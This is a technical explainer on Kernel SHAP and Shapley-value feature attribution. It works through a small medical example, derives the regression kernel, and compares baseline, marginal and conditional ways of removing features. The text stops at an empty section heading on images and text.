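# Kernel SHAP, and why exact interaction values for trees do not carry over to neural networks

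## Explaining one prediction as a game among features

Kernel SHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The user wants to know which features of the input, alone or together, produced the model's output. For example, a bank might ask why an applicant scored 0.28, or a hospital might ask why the model put a patient in the high-risk group. Kernel SHAP gives each feature one score. It needs only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, so it works on any model.

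One score per feature cannot show what two features do jointly. A companion method, SHAP interaction values, covers pairs, but its developers built it for models made of decision trees. The reason for this restriction could be the mathematics, the computation required or the available software, and it determines whether users of neural networks are left without an account of joint effects.

Both methods come from the same group at the University of Washington. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and Kernel SHAP. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) added a fast exact algorithm for trees and interaction values for pairs of features. The SHAP software library's documentation still presents the matrix of pairwise values as a function of its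 tree explainer. By 2025, the 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations. A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), supplies proofs the paper left out and corrects one of its claims.

A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. Random forests and gradient boosted trees are the common kinds of ensemble, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) lists finance, medicine and advertising among their uses. A neural network passes the input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and in all but the smallest networks each feature can affect the output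 along many paths.

Anyone can understand a small tree's prediction by following its path, but a thousand trees or a million weights are too much to read, so the user has to rely on a summary. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish local explanations, which concern an individual prediction, from global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Kernel SHAP is a local method. If a feature is decisive for a few patients and irrelevant to everyone else, a global average makes it look minor, while local explanations for those few patients show its importance.

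### Coalitions and their values

The usual way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it and see what changes. Covert and colleagues found this idea in 26 existing methods and traced it back to John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, which finds causes by comparing cases that differ in one respect. The methods differ in how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. SHAP measures changes in the prediction itself and summarises them with a formula from game theory.

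Most models cannot run on an input with missing features. Removing a feature therefore means replacing its value with a stand-in, usually drawn from background data (a set of reference inputs), and the choice of stand-in affects the answer. Once the user has made that choice, the model has a definite output for every subset of the features. A *coalition* is a subset S that the method keeps while it removes the rest, and the *value function*, or *game*, is the function v(S) that gives the model's output for each coalition. In this game, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. These terms come from cooperative game theory, where the players might be employees and v(S) the profit that a group of them would make.

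The running example, small enough to work by hand, extends one from Lundberg and Lee. Their sickness score is 5 for a patient with a fever or a cough alone, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. These scores are medically odd, but they make the joint effect easy to see. We add a third feature, age, which raises the score by 1 if the patient is over 60, and a fourth, the hospital record number, which the model ignores. The patient is 70 and has both symptoms, so the model's output is 3. The stand-ins all come from one reference patient, a healthy 30-year-old whose score is 0. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call this set-up a single-reference game.

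| | Neither symptom kept | Fever kept | Cough kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age removed | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Age kept | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Keeping or removing the record number changes none of these eight entries, so the table covers all 16 coalitions of the four features.

### Sharing out the difference

The model's output for this patient is 3 points above its output for the reference patient, and the explanation has to divide those 3 points among four features. Two simple rules suggest themselves. One adds each feature alone to the empty coalition and records the change. The other starts from the full input and takes each feature away alone, which is what occlusion, a common method for image models, does with patches of a picture. Both go wrong here:

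| Feature | Added alone | Taken away alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Cough | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Record number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | −5 | 3 |

The features' contributions add up to 11 points under the first rule and −5 under the second, when they should total 3. Each rule measures a feature's effect in a single setting, but fever adds 5 points when cough is absent and subtracts 3 when cough is present.

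Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, averages each feature's credit over every possible order of adding the features. In each order, the features join an empty coalition one at a time, and each is credited with the change in v when it joins. A feature's average credit is its *Shapley value*, which is called a *SHAP value* when the game is one model's prediction for one input.

Four features can be added in 24 orders. In 12 of them, fever comes before cough and adds 5 to the score. In the other 12, it comes after cough and lowers the score by 3, from 5 to 2, or from 6 to 3 if age is already included. Fever's average contribution is (12 × 5 − 12 × 3) / 24 = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for cough. In every order, age adds 1 and the record number adds 0. The SHAP values for fever, cough, age and the record number are therefore 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to the 3 points.

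Many orders repeat the same comparison. The credit that fever gets depends only on which features came before it, and their sequence among themselves makes no difference. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula for the Shapley value of feature i among n features:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features of S precede i. The second is the marginal contribution of i, the change in v when i joins S. For fever there are eight such coalitions. The empty one and the one with all three other features have weight 1/4 each, and the other six have weight 1/12 each. Fever's marginal contribution is 5 for the four coalitions without cough and −3 for the four with it. Each group has half the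 total weight, so the formula gives ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1, as before.

Lundberg and Lee gave 30 people on a crowdsourcing site the original two-symptom story and asked them to divide the score of 2 between fever and cough. The most common answers to this and a second puzzle, about sharing prize money, agreed much better with SHAP values than with two rival methods. This is only mild support for SHAP values, because anyone who thinks that two interchangeable symptoms deserve equal credit, and that the credits should add up to 2, must answer 1 and 1, whether or not they average over orders. A score of 1 for fever also hides the fact that fever does not add 1 in any order.

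### The properties that single it out

The Shapley value is the only way of sharing out v that meets a short list of conditions, and this uniqueness theorem is the main argument for using it. Merrick and Taly list the conditions in their common game-theory form.

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the value of the full coalition, measured from the empty one. In the example, 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same contribution to every coalition get the same credit, as fever and cough do.
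- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes v, such as the record number, gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if a game is the sum of two games, or a weighted sum, the credits combine in the same way.

The sickness score is the sum of a symptom part and an age part, so linearity lets us calculate each part's Shapley values separately and add them. The same property lets an algorithm treat the trees of an ensemble one by one and add the results. Shapley's original list, which the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives, has three axioms because it includes the dummy condition in efficiency.

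Linearity is convenient but hard to justify as a requirement of fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that a single, more intuitive condition can replace both linearity and the dummy axiom. Under this condition, which Young called strong monotonicity, a player's credit must not fall if the game changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it.

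Lundberg and Lee built on Young's theorem and renamed its conditions for machine learning. *Local accuracy* is efficiency with a starting point, so the output for the empty coalition plus all the credits must equal the model's output. *Consistency* is strong monotonicity applied to two models instead of two games. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the input get no credit. This condition is a formality and differs from the dummy axiom, which gives no credit to a feature that is present but never affects the output. The patient's record number is such a feature, and Young derives its credit of 0 from the other conditions.

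Consistency is the condition that rules out plausible-looking alternatives to the Shapley value. Lundberg, Erion and Lee show this with two small trees. The first outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second is the same except that a cough always adds 10, so cough matters more in it. An earlier rule for trees, due to Saabas, follows the patient's path from the root and credits the symptom tested at each step with the resulting change in average output. If all four symptom combinations are equally common, the Saabas credit for cough in a patient with both symptoms falls from 40 in the first tree to 25 in the second, only because the second tree tests for cough first. The Shapley value, with removed symptoms averaged out, rises from 30 to 35.

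The 2017 paper also states that local accuracy, missingness and consistency are enough without a separate symmetry condition, because consistency implies symmetry. Van Batenburg proved that it does not, using a rule that fixes one order of the features in advance and credits each feature with its contribution in that order. If fever comes first, the running example yields 5 for fever, −3 for cough, 1 for age and 0 for the record number. Fever and cough are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal credits, but theirs differ by 8. The credits still add up to 3, as local accuracy requires. The rule is also consistent, since each credit is one of the feature's own marginal contributions and cannot fall when they all rise. (The Saabas rule also uses a single order, but that order changes with the tree, which makes the rule inconsistent.)

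Adding symmetry back to the list of conditions fixes the theorem, and van Batenburg proves the corrected version. The formula printed in the 2017 theorem was also wrong. Van Batenburg gives a case in which its values add up to 1 when they should add up to 2. The 2018 tree paper prints the standard formula given above. These errors don't change correctly computed SHAP values, which already satisfy symmetry. But the three named conditions alone are not enough to prove that SHAP is the only option.

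Even the corrected theorem has a larger limitation, because its conditions determine how to divide a given v but not which v to use. Different ways of removing features define different games, each with its own unique Shapley values, and Merrick and Taly conclude that the axioms do not guarantee a relevant explanation.

### Why nobody enumerates for long

The formula uses v(S) for every coalition S. Each feature is either in or out, so n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. The same values are used for every feature, so explaining all n features takes no more evaluations of v than explaining one. Each v(S) is usually an average over the background rows, which multiplies the number of model calls by the number of rows. The table assumes 100 background rows and a model that takes a millisecond per call.

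| Features | Coalitions | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,600 | 1.6 seconds |
| 14 | 16,384 | about 1.6 million | 27 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 107 billion | 3.4 years |

All of that computation is for one prediction. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more features in the same time. Thirty features is also a modest number. One medical dataset in *Explainable AI for Trees* has 333, and another has 2,185.

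Covert and colleagues note that computing Shapley values requires all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features unless one makes simplifying assumptions about the model or the data. Assuming that the model is a tree, for example, lets an algorithm use the tree's structure to compute the exact values without listing every coalition. Kernel SHAP assumes nothing about the model's structure. It evaluates a sample of the coalitions and estimates the Shapley values from them by weighted linear regression.

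## Kernel SHAP: Shapley values from a weighted regression

Kernel SHAP adapts an earlier method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME also explains one prediction at a time from the model's outputs alone. It removes random subsets of the features, runs the model on each altered input and fits a linear function to the outputs. The function's coefficients, one per feature, are the explanation. For text, the features are usually words. For images, they are patches of similar pixels, which LIME removes by greying them out.

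A linear function cannot match a complicated model everywhere, so LIME tries to match the model only near the original input. An altered input at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²) in the regression, where the user sets the width σ. Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. To keep the explanation short, they first selected a fixed number of features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refitted their coefficients. With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

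Neither the model nor the data determines σ, and its value can change the sign of a coefficient. In the running example, suppose D² is the number of features removed and the fit uses all 16 coalitions. A width of about 1.2 then halves the weight for each feature removed, and the regression gives −1/3 to fever, −1/3 to cough, 1 to age and 0 to the record number. A very wide kernel moves fever's coefficient towards 1, and a very narrow one moves it towards −3. At a width of 1.2, the four coefficients add up to 1/3, although the patient's score is 3 points above the reference.

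Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's linear function has the same form as a Shapley explanation, which is a starting value plus a credit for each feature kept. Only one set of credits satisfies the Shapley conditions, so they looked for the weights that would make LIME's regression return that set.

### The Shapley kernel

Their answer keeps LIME's squared error, drops the penalty that shortens the explanation and replaces the distance-based weights. Let M be the number of features (the n of the Shapley formula) and C(M, s) the number of coalitions of size s. Each coalition of size s gets the weight

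w(s) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, s) × s × (M − s) )

The regression chooses a starting value φ₀ and one credit φᵢ per feature to minimise

Σ w(|S|) × ( v(S) − φ₀ − sum of φᵢ over the features in S )²

where the outer sum runs over all 2ᴹ coalitions. The theorem states that the minimising credits are the Shapley values of v.

The formula divides by zero when s = 0 or s = M, so the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight. Any error at either one would make the total error infinite, so the linear function must match v exactly at both. At the empty coalition, this forces φ₀ = v(∅). At the full coalition, it forces the credits to add up to v(all) − v(∅), which is the efficiency condition. The regression minimises the error over the other 2ᴹ − 2 coalitions, subject to these two equations.

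Software can impose the equations in several ways. Lundberg and Lee use them to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, keep all the credits and add a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to minimise under a constraint. A cruder option is to replace the infinite weights with a large number, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, suggests a million.

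Among the remaining coalitions, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has weight 0.1, while a coalition of five has weight 0.0014. The intuition, from SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Kernel SHAP*, is that a feature's effect is easiest to learn when the feature acts alone or joins nearly all the others. The middle sizes still matter because they contain many more coalitions. The 252 coalitions of five have a total weight of 0.36, compared with 1 for the ten coalitions of one.

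In LIME and Kernel SHAP, a "kernel" is the rule that assigns weights to the points of a regression. This differs from the kernel in a support vector machine, which measures the similarity of two inputs and lets a linear classifier draw curved boundaries. LIME's weights express closeness to the original input, but the Shapley kernel's don't, since the empty coalition has infinite weight despite being as far from the input as a coalition can be.

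### Why the solution is the Shapley value

The least-squares solution depends on the data through a matrix and a list of numbers. The matrix has a row and a column for each feature, and its entry for features i and j is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both. For each feature i, the list has a number bᵢ, the sum of w(|S|) × v(S) over the coalitions that contain i.

The weights depend only on a coalition's size, so they treat all features alike. Every diagonal entry of the matrix therefore has the same value d, and every off-diagonal entry has the same value o. A matrix this regular is easy to invert by hand. With the efficiency constraint, the solution is

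φᵢ = ( v(all) − v(∅) ) / M + ( bᵢ − b̄ ) / ( d − o )

where b̄ is the average of the bᵢ. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total and then gains or loses according to whether the coalitions that contain it have higher values than average.

For the Shapley kernel, d − o is (M − 1)/M. Substituting the weights and grouping the coalitions by size turns the solution into a difference of means:

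φᵢ = (1/M) × [ v(all) − v(∅) + Σ ( mean of v with i − mean of v without i ) ]

In the regression, the sum runs over sizes 1 to M − 1, and both means are over coalitions of the same size. The Shapley formula instead compares coalitions of size s that include i with coalitions of size s − 1 that lack it. Once all sizes are added up, both contain the same means with the same signs, and only the pairing differs.

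This argument compares two formulas directly, so it does not rely on the list of axioms that van Batenburg had to correct. It also shows that only multiples of w(s) give the Shapley value for every game, because any other weighting by size would change how much each size counts in the sum. Multiplying the kernel by a constant does not move the minimum, so some papers print it as 1 / C(M − 2, s − 1), which is w(s) times M. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) sets out the conversion.

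The least-squares form is older than machine-learning explanations. Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published an equivalent constrained minimisation in an econometrics volume in 1988. Lundberg and Lee discovered this earlier work while preparing their paper and credited it in a footnote. They added the link to LIME and the use of the regression as an estimator for model explanations.

A conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper called their proof "incomplete and hastily written". The reviewer expected the accompanying code to check that the regression applies the same coefficients to the values v(S) as the Shapley formula does, but the code compared the final scores for one specific model, and the source of several functions was missing. After Lundberg and Lee responded, the reviewer wrote that they had corrected the issues.

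Later papers supply full proofs. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) proves the constrained version by checking only games in which a single coalition has value 1 and all others have value 0. This is enough because both the Shapley values and the regression solution are linear in v. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the two end coalitions have a finite weight, the solution approaches the Shapley values as that weight grows, which the 2017 paper had argued only informally. It also extends the regression to pairs of features.

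### The algorithm

Solving the full regression would not save any model calls, since it uses v(S) for every coalition. Lundberg and Lee give its cost as proportional to 2ᴹ + M³, where the first term is for the coalitions and the second for solving the equations. Kernel SHAP saves time by running the regression on a sample:

1. Compute v(all) from the input itself and v(∅) from the background data.
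2. Sample coalitions. Draw a size s with probability proportional to (M − 1)/(s(M − s)), then pick a coalition of that size at random.
3. For each sampled coalition, keep the values of its features and fill in the removed ones from the background rows.
4. Call the model on every filled-in row and average the outputs to get v(S).
5. Fit the linear function by least squares, with the credits constrained to add up to v(all) − v(∅).

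Step 2 uses the kernel to set the sampling probabilities, so the fit in step 5 can count each draw equally. A coalition with twice the weight is twice as likely to be drawn. A program can also draw coalitions in some other way and put the weights into the regression. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) uses the same equivalence to treat LIME's exponential kernel as a distribution over altered inputs.

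The fit uses each sampled coalition to estimate all M credits at once. But a random sample lacks the exact symmetry that made the matrix simple, so the result is only an estimate, with an error that depends on the sampling budget. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a recent survey, lists Kernel SHAP and exact Shapley values among methods that compute the same quantity. For any one run, that is strictly true only when the regression includes every coalition.

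Implementations of Kernel SHAP differ in how many coalitions they sample. The R package *kernelshap* evaluates all coalitions for up to eight features by default and combines exact calculation with sampling beyond that. The SHAP library defaults to 2M + 2,048 samples, which exceeds the number of coalitions for up to 11 features. Captum, a library for PyTorch neural networks, implements Kernel SHAP as a variant of its LIME class and defaults to 25 samples, two of which are the full and empty coalitions. With 30 features, 25 samples are too few to determine the credits. Captum's documentation recommends grouping features, for example by treating a patch of an image as one feature.

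The theorem requires a regression without a penalty, but by default the SHAP library first selects ten features with a lasso-type method. A user with 30 features therefore gets at most ten nonzero scores unless they change the setting. This has been the default since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. Selecting features makes explanations shorter, as in LIME, but a feature with a small real effect can end up with a score of 0.

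### The running example by regression

The patient has four features, so M is 4 and there are 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. The kernel gives a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4 to each coalition of one feature, 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8 to each coalition of two, and 1/4 to each coalition of three. The last column of the table shows the fitted linear function's predictions.

| Features kept | Weight | v(S) | Fitted value |
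|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1/4 | 5 | 1 |
| Cough | 1/4 | 5 | 1 |
| Age | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Record number | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever, cough | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| Fever, age | 1/8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fever, record number | 1/8 | 5 | 1 |
| Cough, age | 1/8 | 6 | 2 |
| Cough, record number | 1/8 | 5 | 1 |
| Age, record number | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Fever, cough, age | 1/4 | 3 | 3 |
| Fever, cough, record number | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
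| Fever, age, record number | 1/4 | 6 | 2 |
| Cough, age, record number | 1/4 | 6 | 2 |

Each feature belongs to one coalition of size 1, three of size 2 and three of size 3, so d = 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/4 = 11/8. Each pair of features belongs to one coalition of size 2 and two of size 3, so o = 1/8 + 2/4 = 5/8. The difference d − o is 3/4, which matches the general formula.

For fever, b = ¼ × 5 + ⅛ × (2 + 6 + 5) + ¼ × (3 + 2 + 6) = 5.625. Cough and age have the same total, the record number has 4.875, and the average is 5.4375. An equal share of the 3 points is 0.75. The credits are then:

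- Fever, cough and age: 0.75 + (5.625 − 5.4375)/0.75 = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 each.
- Record number: 0.75 + (4.875 − 5.4375)/0.75 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

These are the values (1, 1, 1, 0) that the average over all 24 orders gave.

This result depends on the constraint on the sum. Without it, but with the starting value still fixed at 0, the same weights give 1.92 each to fever, cough and age, and 0.92 to a record number that the model ignores. Replacing the exact constraint with a weight of one million on the full coalition brings the sum of the credits to 3.000003, which is close enough for practical purposes.

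The linear function fits badly because of the joint effect of fever and cough. It is 4 points too low for all eight coalitions that contain exactly one symptom. In LIME, such a poor fit is a warning, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the quality of the fit to the user. In Kernel SHAP, the credits are exact despite the poor fit, because the theorem holds however far the model is from linear.

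This example does not test the kernel's exact weights. Equal weights on all 14 coalitions, with the same constraint, would also return (1, 1, 1, 0), because no more than two features interact. The two weightings can give different results when three features interact. Suppose the score were 1 for a patient over 60 with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Equal weights would give fever, cough and age 5/16 each and the record number 1/16. The Shapley kernel gives the correct values of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

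### The 2017 efficiency test

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with Shapley sampling, an earlier way of estimating Shapley values. Shapley sampling draws random orders of the features and averages the change in the prediction when a given feature is added. It estimates each feature's Shapley value separately, whereas Kernel SHAP's regression estimates them all together.

The test used two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one input to each tree, Lundberg and Lee tracked how the estimated importance of one feature changed as the number of model evaluations increased. They repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy, particularly with a lasso penalty in the regression. LIME's values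 could differ substantially from the SHAP values, and more samples cannot remove that difference because LIME's weights make it estimate a different quantity.

This is narrow evidence for a general claim about efficiency, because it covers only two trees, with one input and one feature for each. The lasso penalty is also especially well suited to the second tree, which ignores 97 of its 100 features. The exact values for both trees can be computed without an estimator. The first tree has 1,024 coalitions, and the values for the second depend on 8, since the ignored features never change the output. The reviewer who criticised the proof was impressed by the lower variance, but noted that the paper did not discuss running time or recommend a number of evaluations.

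In the same paper, Lundberg and Lee also applied Kernel SHAP to a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, where listing all coalitions of pixels is infeasible. They ran it with 50,000 samples.

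## What model-agnostic means and what the user must still choose

Kernel SHAP is *model-agnostic*, meaning it needs the model's outputs on inputs the user chooses, but not its weights, gradients or internal structure. According to the documentation of Interpret-Community, a Python package that bundles explanation methods, a model only has to offer a prediction function in a standard format, and users can wrap any other model to convert its output. The package classifies Kernel SHAP as model-agnostic and SHAP's explainers for trees, deep networks and linear models as model-specific.

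This kind of access lets an auditor explain a network that a company offers only through a web service, or use the same procedure to explain both a network and a tree ensemble. Since v(S) is defined only in terms of the model's outputs, the game and its Shapley values exist for a network just as they do for a tree.

The user must be able to run the model on thousands of made-up inputs and must choose a single output number to explain. A network that predicts risk might give a probability or its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), and the choice can determine whether two features interact. If two symptoms each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, they don't interact on that scale. They generally do interact on the probability scale, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability less near 0 and 1.

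The user also has to choose how to remove features. Each removal rule defines its own game, so two analysts who choose different rules can get different exact SHAP values for the same patient and the same output of the same network.

### Three ways to remove a feature

The three main rules take replacement values for the removed features from different sources. Below, f is the model, x is the input to explain, and x_S is the part of x that coalition S keeps.

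- *Baseline removal* takes every stand-in from one fixed reference input r, so v(S) = f(x_S, rest of r). The opening example did this with the healthy 30-year-old.
- *Marginal removal* takes the stand-ins from many background rows, whatever the kept values are, and averages the outputs: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, rest of X) ], where X is a random background row.
- *Conditional removal* averages only over inputs that share the kept values: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

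Suppose a coalition keeps the entry "pregnant" and removes the patient's sex. Marginal removal draws the sex from all patients, so many of the completed records describe pregnant men. Conditional removal draws it from pregnant patients only. If the features are statistically independent, the two rules are equivalent.

Marginal values are also called "interventional", and conditional values "observational". Many papers call marginal removal "off-manifold" because it produces inputs outside the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie.

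Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional removal, but to compute them they assumed the features were independent, which turns conditional removal into marginal removal. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal version has since become dominant, and the most widely used packages compute it.

Merrick and Taly proved from linearity that marginal SHAP values are the average of the baseline SHAP values over all background rows. The background data therefore act as a comparison group. In one of their examples, a model gave a rejected loan applicant a default score of 0.28. With all applications as the background, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a SHAP value of 0.00. With only accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, these features had values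 of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

A poorly chosen comparison group can produce meaningless credits. When Merrick and Taly drew the stand-ins evenly from each feature's whole range, one person in a model of incomes got a credit of −0.79 for capital gains despite having none. Over 90% of the people in the dataset had no capital gains, but almost every invented comparison row had some. Averaging can also hide an effect. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had the largest credit of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single rows, but its average credit was only 3 rentals because its positive and negative credits cancelled out.

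### Two columns for one fact

The rules differ most when features are strongly correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, which is adapted here to a hospital. The hospital keeps two records of whether each patient has a fever, one from a nurse and one from a bedside monitor, and they always agree. Half of the patients have a fever. A network outputs 1 if the nurse's record shows a fever and 0 otherwise, and never uses the monitor's record. The output to explain is for a patient with a fever.

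Under marginal removal, v is ½ when the coalition is empty. Keeping only the nurse's entry raises it to 1. Keeping only the monitor's entry leaves it at ½, because the stand-ins for the nurse's entry come from all patients. The nurse's entry therefore gets a credit of ½ and the monitor's gets 0.

Under conditional removal, keeping the monitor's entry restricts the average to patients with a fever. The nurse's entry shows a fever for all of them, so v is 1. Either entry alone raises v from ½ to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. Each entry comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ¼. The dummy axiom still holds for v, but v depends on the monitor's entry under this rule, so the axiom no longer guarantees that a feature the network ignores gets no credit.

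The table adds two more networks to make the disagreement clearer. All three give the same output for every real patient. Each cell shows the credit for the nurse's entry, followed by the credit for the monitor's.

| Network | Baseline (a patient without fever) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the nurse's entry | 1, 0 | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| Uses only the monitor's entry | 0, 1 | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
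| Uses the nurse's entry, but outputs 10 if only the nurse recorded a fever | 5.5, −4.5 | 2.75, −2.25 | ¼, ¼ |

Conditional removal gives the networks the same attributions, while marginal removal gives them different ones, but in the last row the difference comes from an input that never occurs. Whenever the method keeps the nurse's entry and takes the monitor's from a patient without a fever, it creates a record in which the two disagree, and the network's output of 10 for that record enters the average.

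### Faithful to the model or to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition wrong. In the model's computation, the inputs cause the output, so one measures an input's effect by setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they normally do. Marginal removal computes this effect. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features influence each other in the world. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) extends it and concludes that users should avoid conditional removal because it means inferring causation from correlation.

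In practice, conditional values can obscure which features a model uses. Merrick and Taly describe a model for a moving company that recommends every man and no woman. In their data, all good lifters are men. For a male applicant who lifts well, conditional removal gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting ability. Marginal removal gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting ability, which accurately describes the model.

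*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the main case against marginal removal. Neural networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, and marginal removal routinely evaluates them on such inputs. One test in the paper used outliers with 20 features, whose first five contradicted the other 15. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest credits. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal produced far fewer wrong explanations.

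This test is unusually hard on marginal removal, since mixing two rows breaks the correlations that the detector checks. The conditional values also came from the known distribution that generated the data, which users don't have in practice. But the underlying problem is general. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes a class of flexible models for which marginal SHAP values are formally uninformative when the data fill only a thin part of the input space. The model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can therefore make an explanation misleading even if every calculation is correct.

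Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that both rules are legitimate and the choice depends on the purpose. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know about the bank's model. Using data from a lending site, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was close to guaranteed because the model was linear in the log-odds. For a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measured.

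A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response uses a model only to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. Another remedy is to use an elastic net, a relative of the lasso that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so that even marginal values are spread across those genes.

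Conditional values can also help find proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional removal still gave the index credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Similarly, a model that never receives a person's sex may infer it from other columns. Marginal removal gives sex no credit because it is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis could also find the proxy.

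*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws the harsher conclusion from such difficulties that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining models except in narrow settings. Marginal removal is still the better default for a user who wants to know what a particular network computes, because conditional removal gives identical answers for networks that work differently. However, the answers from marginal removal become less trustworthy as the features become more strongly correlated.

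Conditional removal is also much harder to carry out, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) acknowledges. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the data rows that match the kept values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this can fail when every measurement in a patient's record is unique. Keeping any single feature then leaves only the patient's own row, so v already equals the full prediction. The first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over all orderings gives every feature equal credit, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes dataset of 442 patients was enough to cause this.

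Practical methods have to smooth over the gaps in the data. The *shapr* package offers two approaches. One draws stand-ins from an estimated conditional distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and the other trains regression models to predict the network's output from the kept features alone. Either way, errors in the estimate become errors in v. (Tree SHAP has a shortcut of its own, which fills in removed features from the tree's branches.)

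Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise called ManifoldShap in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. It sets the kept features as marginal removal does but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. A separate classifier must decide which inputs are realistic, and *RelShap* (2026) notes that the explanations may depend on that classifier's quality.

The choice of removal rule may matter less for decisions than the long dispute over it suggests. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight removal rules in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the rules made the reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation. But conditional removal raised the odds of higher confidence by 58%, while marginal removal had no clear effect on confidence. The models were logistic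 regressions and tree ensembles, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

### Images and text

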